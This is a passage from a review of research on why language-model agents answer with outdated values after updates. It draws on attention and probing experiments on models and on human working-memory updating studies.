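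The models may have run out of room for their reasoning before they could answer, a risk that led Wang and Sun to test reasoning models only up to about 100 updates. But Chattaraj and Raj excluded sessions from which they could extract fewer than half the categories, so truncated answers would explain the zeros only if a level without usable sessions counted as zero. Individual scores also call for some caution because, by the same arithmetic, GPT-5's score of 186.4 on first values is about four points too high for a model that got only 38 per cent right at the top level.

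How much a model reasons also seems to matter. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write at most one sentence of reasoning before its answer. With 256 old values, this raised its score from 3 to 4 correct answers out of 36, and it gave an old value in the other 32 cases. A sentence of reasoning did help Qwen2.5-7B when there were at most eight old values. Prompting a model to reason briefly evidently does not make up for an inability to work through a long history.

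### Simple overwrites and the newest models

The best models now handle simple overwrites correctly when the change is explicit and the question concerns a single value. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had perfect scores, and Guo and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra also answered correctly in all 50 dialogues they gave it, though each contained only one or four old values. With 256 old values, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 answered 34 of 36 questions correctly and gave an old value for the other two. In *Supersede*, Patel (2026) used generated histories in which every change was explicit, and the leading models scored 100 per cent when they could read the whole history.

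The best models can also act on such changes. Guo and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 book venues or schedule sessions after users had revised, overridden or withdrawn their requirements. Each model made the best choice in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. In the rest, it gave no answer that the scoring program could read, so none of the readable answers relied on an outdated requirement.

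These results make interference a less likely explanation for stale beliefs in the strongest agents. Those agents should have little difficulty with a room that has moved three or four times if each move is stated plainly. This does not apply to smaller and compressed models, which many agents run on because they are cheap. The perfect scores also come from questions about one value at a time, so an agent that must report dozens of values at once may still give outdated ones.

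Real conversations remain somewhat harder than generated histories. Patel tested GPT-5.4 on 78 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories, about facts that a user had stated in one session and changed in a later one. Given only the sessions that contained the relevant facts, about two per question, GPT-5.4 answered 92 per cent correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 91 per cent correctly. Patel attributes the difference from generated histories to people often paraphrasing changes or leaving them implicit. Interference probably did not cause most of the remaining errors, because there were so few earlier values to compete with the current one. The models may instead have failed to recognise that a new statement replaced an earlier one.

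## What happens inside the model when the old value wins

When a small model reads that a meeting has moved to room 7 and still writes "room 4", it may have lost the new room during processing, or it may have both rooms available and pick the wrong one. Guo and colleagues argue that the new value usually survives but the model fails to select it. They support this selection account with probes, attention measurements, and experiments that changed parts of a model while it ran. Most of this work used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which both often give old values in the dialogues about changing preferences.

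### Whether the current value is still there

Guo and colleagues used a probe, a classifier that reads the model's last layer and gives a probability to each of the 21 values that occur in the dialogues. When the model answered with an old value, the probe gave the current value a mean probability of 84.8 per cent in Qwen and 82.2 per cent in Llama, compared with 3.2 to 6.4 per cent with shuffled labels. After adjustment for prompt length, the probability of the current value was about seven percentage points lower on these errors than on correct answers. The current value can therefore still be read from the last layer when the model answers with an old one, though slightly less easily.

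*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result from a task with competing variables. When a model chose the wrong candidate, a probe of its last layer still identified the right one 73.9 per cent of the time, 37 times the chance rate.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested whether the information a probe relies on also drives a model's answers. The probe separated true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. The experiment split the model's activity into simpler features and removed some of them. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour changed up to 27 per cent of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing random ones changed 1 per cent.

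A probe can also learn shortcuts. When users in Guo and colleagues' dialogues return to an old choice near the end, it is always the most recent old one. A probe trained on many such dialogues could learn to rule out the value that comes up again, a shortcut the model had no chance to learn. The comparison with shuffled labels wouldn't reveal this, because shuffling also destroys the shortcut.

*Lost with a Map* found much less information at the moment of action. It tested eight models on dialogues in which users ask for services such as bookings and sometimes change their minds. Both values stayed readable where the user had stated them. A probe choosing between the two was right 87 to 90 per cent of the time at the old mention and 89 to 94 per cent at the new one. But just before the model acted, a probe identified the current value only 48 to 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50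 per cent for guessing.

The difference probably depends in part on what the model is doing when the probe reads its activity. Guo and colleagues' dialogues end with a question that names the variable, so the model is already retrieving that value. In *Lost with a Map*, the model is about to write a whole database query and hasn't started on any particular item. A probe identified an item's exact value in 18 to 31 per cent of cases at that point, and in 62 to 94 per cent once the experimenters supplied the item's name. An agent that is about to send invitations, when nobody has asked about the room, is more like the model before it is given the item's name. A probe may not be able to read Room 7 until the agent starts to fill in the room.

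On controlled dialogues where the probe picked the wrong value, three of the larger models still chose the right one 76 to 82 per cent of the time.

### Where attention goes

Attention weights each earlier token by how well it matches the position about to produce the answer. In each attention unit, or head, that position has a query and every earlier token has a key. Both are lists of numbers, and the better they match, the higher the token's score and the more weight it gets. Each token also has content to pass on, called its "value". This use of the word is unrelated to the old and current values of a variable.

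For each head, Guo and colleagues added up the weight on old mentions, *A*ₒₗ𝒹, and the weight on the current one, *A*꜀ᵤᵣᵣₑₙₜ, and calculated the old share:

old share = A(old) / [A(old) + A(current)]

In Qwen, the average old share was 19.4 percentage points higher on old-value errors than on correct answers, after adjustment for prompt length. Llama gave old values as readily as Qwen, but its difference was only 1.2 points, and the uncertainty range included zero. An average over all heads could hide a large shift in a few of them, but this measurement does not support the account in Llama.

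Guo and colleagues also compared dialogues that contained a conflicting update with dialogues of the same length that didn't. In five models, the conflict moved attention towards the old value, an effect they call attention drift. Drift may make errors more likely, but it happened even when the model answered correctly, and four of the five models rarely gave an old value in this test.

### Swapping parts between a failed run and a successful one

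To find out what causes the errors, Guo and colleagues took 120 prompts on which Qwen had given an old value and built a successful twin for each. The twin had the same values in the same places, but the earlier assignments belonged to other variables. This is like changing "the budget meeting is in room 4" to "the design meeting is in room 4" and leaving everything else alone. They then copied one part of the model's activity from the successful run into the failed one and measured how far the answer moved:

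R = 100 × (g_replaced − g_failed) / (g_successful − g_failed)

Here *g* is the model's score for the current value minus its score for the old one. An *R* of 100 means the swap restored the whole difference between the runs, and a negative *R* means it pushed the model further towards the old value.

Replacing the model's internal state in late layers with the state from a successful run restored 78 per cent of the difference on average, while doing so in early or middle layers restored nothing. The late result does little to identify the cause of the error, because by those layers the successful run has mostly reached the right answer, and copying its state would help whatever the cause.

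The keys are better evidence because they affect which tokens get attention, not what those tokens pass on. Replacing the keys of the old assignments restored 49 per cent of the difference, while replacing the key of the current assignment made matters worse (*R* = −21). Much of the problem in Qwen therefore seems to be that the old assignments match the question too well.

In Pythia-160M, a much smaller model with only 144 heads, Guo and colleagues identified heads that favoured old values and removed them. This corrected 38.4 per cent of old-value errors on new examples. Removing random sets of heads from the same layers corrected 8.7 per cent on average, though some sets corrected up to about 30 per cent. One of the most important heads gave the current value a weight of 0.75 when the model was right and 0.40 when it gave an old value. In another, the weight fell from 0.57 to 0.08. The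 content that these heads could pass on from the current value hardly changed.

Pythia could also come to favour the old value well after the update. It favoured the old value immediately after the update in 39 of 121 errors, and only after later text in the other 82. When the question came straight after the update, replacing the current assignment's key with one from a successful run corrected 93 per cent of errors. When the rest of the conversation came first, including another mention of the old value, the same replacement corrected 9 per cent. The probe's probability for the current value also fell, from 0.81 to 0.35. In this very small model, then, the current value partly fades as well as losing to the old one.

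*Lost with a Map* found a related change in its larger models by blocking access to one mention at a time. Right after an update, the models depended more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, four models showed no clear difference, and the other four depended more on the old mention. An agent could therefore take in the move to room 7 correctly and still revert to room 4 as it works.

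### How several old values outweigh the current one

Guo and colleagues explain the competition with a simplified model that has one layer of attention. It copies each value with a probability equal to that value's attention weight. Attention turns every score *s* into a positive number, exp(*s*/*T*), and divides it by the total so that the weights add up to one. The temperature *T* sets how much differences between scores matter. If the current value has score *s_c* and there are *k* old values with scores *s*₁ to *s_k*, the current value's share is:

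P(current) = exp(s_c/T) / [exp(s_c/T) + exp(s₁/T) + … + exp(s_k/T)]

Suppose *T* is 1, the current value scores 2 and every old value scores 1. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, the current value's share with one old value is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. With three old values the share is 0.48, and with ten it is 0.21. The share falls because there are more old values, even though the current value is still present and its score is still 2.

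When all old values have the same score *s_o*, dividing the top and bottom of the formula by exp(*s_c*/*T*) gives a simpler version:

P(current) = 1 / [1 + k · exp(−(s_c − s_o)/T)]

The gap between the scores would have to grow from 1 to about 3.3 to keep the current value's share at 0.73 against ten old values. Values that match the question poorly reduce the share much less. If the ten other values were the rooms of other meetings and scored −3, the current room's share would be 0.94. This fits the finding that old values cause errors mainly when they belong to the variable in question.

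In *Learning to Forget* (2026), Xie uses the special case in which all *n* values score the same, so each has a share of 1/*n*. Xie takes this to explain the decline that Wang and Sun reported in *Unable to Forget* (2025), but the two curves have different shapes. A share of 1/*n* falls by five percentage points between 10 and 20 values and by only half a point between 100 and 200, whereas Wang and Sun found drops of about the same size over both ranges. The formula with a fixed gap fits better because, plotted against the logarithm of *k*, it gives an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight in the middle.

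These shares don't predict accuracy, however. With ten old values, the current one has a share of 0.21 and each old one has only 0.08, so a model that always writes the most likely value would still be right. Guo and colleagues mostly ran their models this way. Under those conditions, extra old values would cause an error only if one of them matched the question better than the current value did, or if later layers distorted the result. Having more old values does make it more likely that one will match unusually well.

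A more recent value doesn't always get a higher score either. Many models represent position by rotating keys and queries, which makes scores rise and fall with distance. Guo and colleagues give an example with a single rotation that repeats every ten positions. A current value one position back gets about six times as much attention as an old value five positions back. If both move five positions further back, the ratio reverses, although their order is the same. Real models combine many rotations and can learn to favour recent text, so the example shows only that this way of representing position doesn't automatically favour the latest value.

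### Redirecting attention

If attention determines which value the model gives, shifting attention toward the current value should change the answer. Guo and colleagues added a number β to the attention scores of the current value's tokens in selected heads and subtracted it from those of the old values' tokens. In the example with ten old values, a β of 1 would raise the current value's share of attention from 0.21 to 0.67. They adjusted β to each prompt for five models and used a fixed β for two. They chose the heads and settings on 240 dialogues and tested them on the other 960.

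For comparison, they inserted a reminder of the current value just before the question, without redirecting attention. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the results for redirected attention in the last column.

| Model | Unchanged | Attention redirected | Reminder | Old-value errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.5 | 95.2 | 99.3 | 678 of 711 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.7 | 93.1 | 68.9 | 514 of 541 |
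| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7 | 88.6 | 65.4 | 395 of 467 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4 | 81.4 | 98.4 | 564 of 674 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.1 | 91.9 | 82.8 | 407 of 455 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (fixed β) | 37.6 | 68.9 | 88.0 | 208 of 487 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (fixed β) | 40.5 | 41.7 | 98.5 | 13 of 491 |

With an adjusted β, every model kept at least 98 per cent of the answers it had already got right. Redirecting attention to random positions made almost no difference, and reversing the direction lowered accuracy. These controls are good evidence that attention to the two sets of mentions can determine the answer. They don't show that attention caused the original error in every model, because redirecting it also worked well in Llama-3.1-8B, where attention had shown no clear difference between errors and correct answers.

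The plain reminder worked better than redirected attention in all three Qwen models and in Mistral, but worse in Gemma and both Llama models. Llama-3.1-8B was wrong in about a third of the dialogues even with the right answer stated just before the question, so a reminder in an agent's context may not be enough if the agent runs on a model like this one.

Redirecting attention isn't a practical remedy yet. It relies on a parser, a program supplied with the possible variables and values and the sentence patterns users follow to change them. The parser has to find the current value before the method can direct attention to it, so the parser could answer the question by itself. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which providers of closed models don't normally give.

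### When the model finds the right item and misreads it

Guo and colleagues' simplified model treats each value as a separate item that attention can select cleanly. In *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) found that real models keep items less separate. The models held several items in overlapping patterns of activity, called entangled representations, and had to suppress the others to recall one, rather than copying it directly from the context. Performance improved when the experimenters suppressed some of the information about the items themselves. Models of this general design can avoid such errors, since a two-layer model trained on the tasks learned to do them perfectly.

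*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested whether models' errors come from retrieving information from the wrong place or from misreading what they retrieve. It used the N-back task, in which a person or model is given a stream of letters and must report whether each one matches the letter *N* places earlier. The study covered 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters.

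When the models missed a match, their most important heads had usually attended to the right letter. In the typical model, these heads attended elsewhere on 16 per cent of misses when the letter was two places back, and on 7 and 8 per cent when it was three and four places back. Gong then modified the models and measured how well they separated matches from non-matches. Chance is 0 on this scale, and the typical unmodified model scored 0.91 at four places back. Scores rose by about 0.05 when Gong sharpened attention in the top three heads, and by about 0.60 when Gong removed half of the information about the identity of the other letters. Gong concludes that the bottleneck is readout, the step where the model uses what it has found, because content from other items leaks into the decision.

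A missed match isn't much like an old-value error, so this result may not contradict Guo and colleagues, who found attention on the wrong value. Wrongly accepting a lure is a closer parallel. A lure is a letter that matches the current one but sits at the wrong distance, for example three places back instead of two. Like room 4, it fits the question in every way except its place in the sequence. In 91 to 96 per cent of cases where models accepted a lure, they had attended more to a neighbouring item, usually the lure itself, than to the right letter. When the task was to look two places back, a probe could still detect that the match was in the wrong place for 95 per cent of these errors. So for the errors that most resemble stale beliefs, both studies found attention on the wrong item and readable information that could have prevented the mistake.

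The small benefit of sharpening is also not evidence against redirecting attention. Sharpening amounts to lowering *T* in the formula, which strengthens whatever preference a head already has, while redirecting attention can reverse that preference. In the example with ten old values, halving *T* would double the current value's share to 0.42. If the old values had the higher scores, halving *T* would reduce the current value's share instead.

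The studies disagree about where most of the interference arises. Guo and colleagues place it in the matching of queries and keys, while Gong emphasises the mixing of content, as do Xiong and colleagues. The answer may depend on the task, because finding the latest room doesn't require comparing two letters a set distance apart. It may also depend on the model. In Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model Gong tested, the top heads attended elsewhere on 68 per cent of misses at two places back and 51 per cent at three, far more than in the typical model.

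### Hiding outdated entries

As a model reads, the software stores each token's key and content in a cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Xie proposes SleepGate, a system that would suppress outdated entries in this cache. It is modelled on theories that sleep weakens memories the brain no longer needs. One part detects when a later entry concerns the same thing as an earlier one. Another gives each entry a retention score *r* between 0 and 1 and adds 5 · ln *r* to its attention score. An *r* of 0.01 lowers the attention score by about 23, which leaves the entry almost no weight. SleepGate learns which entries to suppress, unlike Guo and colleagues' parser, which follows fixed rules.

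Xie tested the system in a model with only about 793,000 parameters, using artificial sequences that updated a single item. The model gave the latest value 97 per cent of the time after ten values but only 16.5 per cent after thirty, when 62 per cent of its answers were old values. Xie suggests that small amounts of attention to 29 old entries may add up, but also considers that the system may have failed to recognise many entries as outdated. The second explanation is more likely, because lowering a score by 23 leaves an entry with about a ten-billionth of its former weight.

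Accuracy never exceeded 18 per cent with any of five other ways of managing the cache. That comparison is weak evidence about interference, because the model with an ordinary cache was right only 8 per cent of the time even when the item had a single value, so nothing could interfere. SleepGate's training also rewarded it specifically for retrieving current values after suppression.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, hid old records from eight existing models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In one task, a record gave a duration of 12 hours and a later one changed the number to 18, with the unit still to be taken from the first record. Hiding the old record strengthened the preference for the new number in all eight models, as the selection account predicts. But six gave fewer complete answers, because they left out the unit, got it wrong or failed to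 stop writing. When Zhou and colleagues hid only the old number, every model answered all 60 questions correctly. In the meeting example, hiding the whole calendar entry for room 4 could also hide the time of the meeting.

Traces of a record also remain after it is hidden, because the model processed the later text while the record was still visible. Zhou and colleagues examined these traces with questions that required several linked facts. Qwen3-32B answered 84 per cent of questions about the current state correctly with the old records hidden, and 96 per cent when it also reprocessed the later text without access to them. Its accuracy on questions about the past fell from 82 to 45 per cent. An agent would need that history to redirect people who were told to go to room 4.

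### Whether the account extends to larger models

Most of the evidence about internal mechanisms comes from models with at most 14 billion parameters. The strongest reasoning models make few or no old-value errors on simple overwrites, so there is little to examine, and outside researchers usually can't inspect their internals.

The available evidence suggests that old values still have some influence in larger models, but that these models are better at choosing the current value. *Lost with a Map*, which included two models of about 70 billion parameters, used pairs of dialogues that were identical except for a final cue about which of two values was current. Llama-70B chose correctly in both dialogues of a pair 72 per cent of the time, against 3 per cent for Qwen-7B. Across the eight models, hiding a mention reduced support for its value by 14.7 units of log probability if the value was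 current and by 6.3 if it was outdated, so the models gave outdated mentions less weight but did not ignore them.

The components involved may also change with model size. Gong found that removing the ten most important attention heads did less damage in larger models, while removing content from competing items helped those models more. A fix that targets a few heads may therefore work less well in a large model, even if items still compete.

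Reasoning could also change the competition. Guo and colleagues measured internal activity in models that answered immediately, whereas a reasoning model can write "the latest room is 7" before it acts. In the formula, a second mention of room 7 with the same score would raise room 7's share against ten old values from 0.21 to 0.35. Repeating room 4 in a draft or note would lower that share.

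## What it costs people to replace an item in working memory

Interference can cause an agent that has both an old value and the current one to choose the wrong one. An agent could also fail earlier, by reading about a change but never working out the current value. Research on human working memory suggests why this might happen. Many psychologists treat updating, or changing the contents of working memory to match the present state, as an operation separate from storing and recalling. On this view, updating takes time and can fail even when a person has taken in the new information.

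### The price of a single change

In a running-memory task, people follow a list of unknown length and recall the last few items when it stops. After the first few, each new item makes an old one irrelevant. In *Memory updating in working memory*, Morris and Jones (1990) played irrelevant speech during this task or occupied people's inner voice. Both disturbances made recall worse. Having to update also affected recall, but neither disturbance changed the size of that effect. Morris and Jones concluded that one mechanism keeps the sounds in mind and another, part of the system that directs attention, does the updating. However, longer lists not only require more updates but also leave more old items to interfere, and a test at the end can't show how long each update took.

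Kessler and Meiran (2006), in *All Updateable Objects in Working Memory Are Updated Whenever Any of Them Are Modified*, measured how long updates took. Students kept a running count for triangles, or separate counts for triangles and rectangles. On each trial they saw a shape containing an instruction such as "+2", applied it to that shape's count and pressed a key. On a fifth of the trials they added or subtracted zero, so the count stayed the same. The updating cost is the extra time they took on trials where the count changed.

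Keeping a second count slowed students by 217 milliseconds when the number stayed the same and by 889 milliseconds when it changed, although they changed only one count at a time. In a later experiment with only eight people, remembering a second number that never changed didn't noticeably increase the extra time that updating took. This suggests that the slowdown came from having a second number that might change, not from having more to remember.

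When a task uses arithmetic to update items, part of the delay is the time it takes to do the sum. In *Two Dissociable Updating Processes in Working Memory* (Kessler and Meiran, 2008), people did no sums. They saw one to three digits in frames and pressed a key once they had memorised the latest set. With three digits, people took longer the more digits had changed. Changing a single digit also took longer in larger sets. Kessler and Meiran infer that people first change the individual items and then bind the whole set together again.

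In Kessler and Meiran's last experiment, the screen showed only the digits that changed, with asterisks in place of the others. People now replaced all three digits faster than they replaced one or two. If they had swapped digits one by one, replacing three should have taken longest. Kessler and Meiran conclude that people have to take the old set apart to change some of it, but can discard a whole set at once.

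### Retrieving, transforming and substituting

In 2010 Ecker, Lewandowsky, Oberauer and Chee divided updating into retrieval, transformation and substitution. Suppose a person knows that a meeting is in room 4 and hears that it has moved three rooms along. They have to retrieve the 4, transform it by adding three, and substitute 7 for 4. If they hear "the meeting is now in room 7", they only have to substitute. The experimenters used updating steps with every combination of these components, so they could estimate each one separately.

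*Individual differences in updating are not related to reasoning ability and working memory capacity* (Frischkorn, von Bastian and colleagues, 2022) summarises results showing that people with a larger working memory capacity were more accurate at retrieving items (a correlation of 0.55) and transforming them (0.49), but not at substituting them. Ecker and colleagues took this to mean that substitution is the only component specific to updating. Handling an email that says rooms 4 and 7 are swapping bookings requires retrieval, transformation and substitution, so someone who does it badly may have no trouble with substitution.

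### Removing an item before its replacement arrives

Substitution has two parts, removing the old item and storing the new one. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Oberauer (2013), in *Removal of Information from Working Memory*, tried to time removal alone. People memorised three letters, each in its own frame. One frame then turned red to show that its letter was about to change, and the new letter appeared either 200 or 1,500 milliseconds later. People pressed a key when they had updated their memory, and the next change followed. After 1 to 21 changes, they had to recall the latest letter in each frame. Rey-Mermet and colleagues explain that the chance of stopping was 10 per cent after every change, so people had a reason to keep updating their memory throughout.

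The red frame shows which letter will be replaced but not what will replace it, so people can use the wait to remove the old letter but not to store the new one. If removal takes time, they should respond faster after the long wait because they have already done part of the updating. In an experiment with 69 students, people took 1.17 seconds after the long wait and 1.53 seconds after the short one when one or two letters changed. When all three letters changed, the long wait saved only about 0.05 seconds, as expected if people can clear a whole set at once.

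When the "new" letter was the same as the old one, the repetition saved people 265 milliseconds after the short wait, presumably because the letter was still in memory. After the long wait it saved only 86 milliseconds, which suggests that people had already removed most of the letter. Ecker and colleagues therefore consider it unlikely that people use the wait just to find the right frame rather than to remove the old letter, since finding the frame early wouldn't explain why the repetition saved less time.

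Removal probably doesn't account for all the time saved, though. Ecker and colleagues fitted this formula to the response times, in milliseconds:

time = 704 + 156*E* + 87*R* + 393*S* − 95*ES*

Here *E* is the number of letters to store, *R* is the number to remove, and *S* is the number of times a person switches between keeping letters and changing them. Suppose the second and third letters change. Ecker and colleagues assume that after a short wait a person still has to switch once and remove two letters, which gives 1,393 milliseconds. After a long wait, they assume the person has already switched and removed one letter, which gives 1,103 milliseconds. The early removal saves 87 milliseconds and the early switch saves 203, for a total of 290.

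Ecker and colleagues describe removal with a computer model of memory called SOB, which stores a letter by strengthening the connections between that letter and its frame. SOB removes the letter by retrieving it and weakening the same connections. Nothing in SOB fades with time, so without removal old letters would accumulate and interfere with new ones.

*In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* (Frischkorn and von Bastian, 2021) reports the same pattern for other material. After the longer wait, 237 young adults updated digits 248 milliseconds faster and letters 395 milliseconds faster, but locations only 139 milliseconds faster, even though locations took more than twice as long to update as digits.

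### Opening and closing the gate

The cost of switching fits gating models of working memory. In these models, a gate opens to let new information replace old and closes to protect what is already there. Working memory needs the gate because it has to stay up to date without losing information that is still needed.

*Dissociating working memory updating and automatic updating* (Rac-Lubashevsky and Kessler, 2016) introduced the reference-back task to measure the cost of updating working memory. People see an X or an O in a red or blue frame and say whether it matches the letter in the most recent red frame. If the current frame is red, they must also remember its letter for later comparisons, and if it is blue, they must keep the old one. The cost of opening the gate to working memory is the extra time people take on a red frame that follows a blue one, compared with a red frame that follows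 another red one. The cost of closing the gate is the extra time they take on a blue frame that follows a red one, compared with a blue frame that follows another blue one.

The results were puzzling because the leading gating model assumes that the gate is normally closed, so closing it should be easy. *Working memory updating for free items and for item-to-context bindings* (Kessler and Verschooren, 2025) lists six earlier experiments. In the three with pauses of less than two seconds between letters, opening the gate added 68 to 106 milliseconds and closing it added 125 to 189. In the three with longer pauses, opening and closing added about the same amount of time.

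Kessler and Verschooren compared pauses of one and four seconds and found that closing the gate slowed responses more than opening it did, but only after the short pause. Most of the difference came from trials when people answered "different" twice in a row. Suppose the letter to remember is X, and an O appears in a blue frame. Comparing the two letters brings the O into memory even though the person doesn't need to keep it. If another blue O appears a second later, the first is still in memory and speeds up the answer. This makes responses unusually fast when the gate stays closed, so closing it seems slow by comparison.

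This suggests that single items enter working memory automatically when people attend to them, and that the gate controls which item is bound to which role or place. An earlier experiment by Kessler and others supports this. People who had one letter to remember responded faster to letters they had to store than to letters they could ignore, but storing a letter made them slower when they had to remember one letter for a left frame and another for a right frame. Someone who reads "room 7" may therefore have the number in mind immediately but need a further step to attach it to the meeting in place of room 4.

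The evidence that repeated answers play a role is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the pause. Kessler and Verschooren noticed the role of repeated answers while exploring data from 20 students. In a second experiment with 39 students, the same kind of trials again showed the effect, but a broader test of whether the effect depended on the sequence of answers was inconclusive.

### When replacement fails

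Most of these experiments measure how long successful updates take. Taylor, Tomić and colleagues (2022) looked at failed updates in *Working memory is updated by reallocation of resources from obsolete to new items*. Twelve people saw three coloured discs, and then a disc of a new colour appeared where one of the discs had been. When they later picked the colour for that place from a colour wheel, they chose the old colour on 10 of 288 trials (3.5 per cent). On the other trials, they recalled the new colour about as precisely as a colour they had seen twice. People therefore usually replaced the old colour completely, but occasionally failed to replace it at all.

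When all three discs changed, people chose an old colour on 6 per cent of trials, so replacing a whole set may be faster but evidently isn't more reliable. Extra time didn't help either. In a third experiment, old colours made up none of the answers one second after the change, 5.6 per cent after two seconds and 6.9 per cent after four. Taylor and colleagues point out that people may have missed some of the new colours and so had nothing to update with.

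Failures are more common in harder tasks. In one of the tasks that Frischkorn and colleagues analysed, 111 people recalled 95 per cent of verbal items correctly when nothing had changed, but 72 per cent after some items had changed. The trials with changes also lasted longer and contained more old items, so updating may not explain the whole drop.

The timing of removal also matters. In *Removing information from working memory with a delay*, Dames, Li and colleagues (2024) showed people six words in six boxes and only afterwards marked which words they could forget. People recognised those words just as well as the others but were much worse at remembering which box each had been in. Removal had apparently weakened the link between each word and its box but left the word itself in memory.

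This late removal didn't help people remember the other words. In the second experiment, with 241 people, participants remembered three words no better when they could forget the other three than when they had to keep all six. In an earlier study by Dames and Oberauer, people learned right after each word whether they could forget it, and they remembered the rest as well as if the forgotten words had never appeared. Dames and colleagues suggest that people can accurately undo the storage of a word while it is fresh, but later have to retrieve it first and may weaken the wrong links. Alternatively, late removal may free up capacity that can't be used to add detail about words no longer on the screen.

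### Is removal a separate ability?

Rey-Mermet and colleagues tested 110 students and found that those who were quick to remove one kind of item from working memory, whether letters, digits or words, also tended to be quick with the others. This is what we would expect if removal is an ability of its own. The quicker students did not do better on tests of ignoring distractions, so removal is probably not just a general skill at resisting interference.

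Whether removal matters for thinking more broadly is less clear. Ecker and colleagues found no correlation between removal speed and working memory capacity in a fuller account of their experiments, also called *Removal of information from working memory* (2014). Singh and others reported weak correlations in 2018, between 0.23 and 0.30 in size. Frischkorn and von Bastian found only small and inconsistent links between removal and reasoning ability. Frischkorn and colleagues estimate that just 15 per cent of the differences between people in updating tasks are specific to updating. The rest mainly reflect how well people hold information in mind.

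These findings are a good reason to doubt that skill at updating contributes much to intelligence. They are much weaker evidence that no updating step exists, because there would also be few differences between people if everyone carried out that step about equally well.

### What the updating explanation predicts for agents

The hypothesis for agents is that a stale belief survives because the agent reads about a change without carrying out the step that would produce the new state. People mostly take longer when they have to update, since these tasks wait for them to press a key. A language model normally does the same amount of calculation for every token it reads, so it can't slow down for a difficult sentence unless it writes out some reasoning. A missing step should therefore show up as an error.

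Dependent changes, in which each new state has to be worked out from the one before, test this hypothesis better than plain overwrites. Plain overwrites hardly test it, because if three emails say that the meeting is now in room 7, then room 10, then room 13, an agent can ignore the first two and copy the number from the last. Suppose instead that the meeting starts in room 4 and three emails each say that all meetings are moving three rooms along. The only room number in the text is 4, so there is no series of old values to interfere. If updating is the problem, the agent should still make more errors after three such emails than after one. There is little reason to expect interference to cause that increase if the texts are equally long.

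The explanations should also lead to different wrong answers. An agent that missed one of the three moves would send people to room 10, a number that appears nowhere in the text. One that missed all three would choose room 4, which interference also predicts, so a test needs more than one change to separate the explanations. The test also needs a control for arithmetic, such as asking the same model for 4 + 3 + 3 + 3.

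Errors should also depend on whether the agent carries out an updating step after each change. An agent that has to write down the current room after every email should do better than one that reads all the emails and then sends the invitations. With plain overwrites, this improvement would be ambiguous, because writing "room 7" also adds another mention of the current value, which could offset the old one. With dependent changes, the current room isn't in the text until the agent works it out. Deleting "room 4" also distinguishes the explanations. It should reduce interference after a plain overwrite, but with dependent changes it removes the starting number, which the agent still needs if it hasn't worked out the moves.

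If models resemble Kessler and Meiran's students, an agent should also make more errors when it tracks several facts that might change than when it tracks one such fact alongside several fixed ones. This prediction is more speculative because it concerns errors, while the effect in the students was a slowdown that may come from how people bind items together.

Agents also differ from people in when they have to update. Someone doing a running-memory task has to update as each item arrives because they can't go back to earlier ones, but an agent's context may still contain every email when it writes the invitations. The agent could therefore wait until then to work out the room and still get it right. Skipping the update after each change would cause a stale belief only if the agent also failed to work out the room before it acted.

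## Whether language models work out the current state, and when

An agent that still has every message in its context can wait to work out the current state until it needs it. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined when models work out the state, using a task about seven boxes. The text first gives the contents of each box, such as a peach in Box 1 and a clock and a jar in Box 2. Instructions then add objects to boxes, remove them or move them to another box. The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to fill in the contents without writing any reasoning first.

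### No running record

A model that tracked objects as it processed the text would encode the location of every object by the end, whichever box the question asked about. To test for this, Tang and colleagues trained probes on the model's internal activity at the last word before the answer. "Global" probes had to identify which box held a particular object, while "local" probes had to tell whether the object was in the box the question asked about. In CodeLlama-13B, a model from Meta trained on computer code, global probes were right less than 30 per cent of the time about objects in the text, compared with about 12 per cent for guessing. Local probes were right nearly 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

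The 90 per cent figure overstates how well the local probes worked, because any given box holds few of the objects and a probe can score well by usually answering no. By a stricter measure, the probes identified 63 per cent of the objects in the box, and 57 per cent of the objects they predicted to be in the box were actually there. Probes did much worse at the end of each instruction, where a model that updated step by step should already represent the box's new contents. There they identified 29 per cent of the objects in the box, and only 13 per cent of the objects they predicted to be in it were correct.

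A model could also process the changes in order only after it reaches the question, handling early ones in its lower layers and later ones in its higher layers. If so, the box's earlier contents should be easiest to read in the lower layers, but Tang and colleagues found no such order. They conclude that the models gather the relevant instructions in parallel once they reach the question. Failed probes are weak evidence on their own, but the models' mistakes with "remove" make the conclusion more convincing.

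*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) traces a related mechanism in Gemma and Llama models. A small group of attention heads carries forward information about which attribute belongs to which entity, and the model uses the updated link when a question names the entity. The model may therefore do some preparation while reading, even if it settles the answer only at the end.

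### How the models take an object out of a box

Tang and colleagues found that the models handle "remove" by attaching a kind of tag to the object, which later makes them less likely to name it. When they erased the tag at the word for the object, CodeLlama listed the removed object again. Erasing it at the box number had no such effect. The tag therefore suppresses the object everywhere, not just in the box it was removed from.

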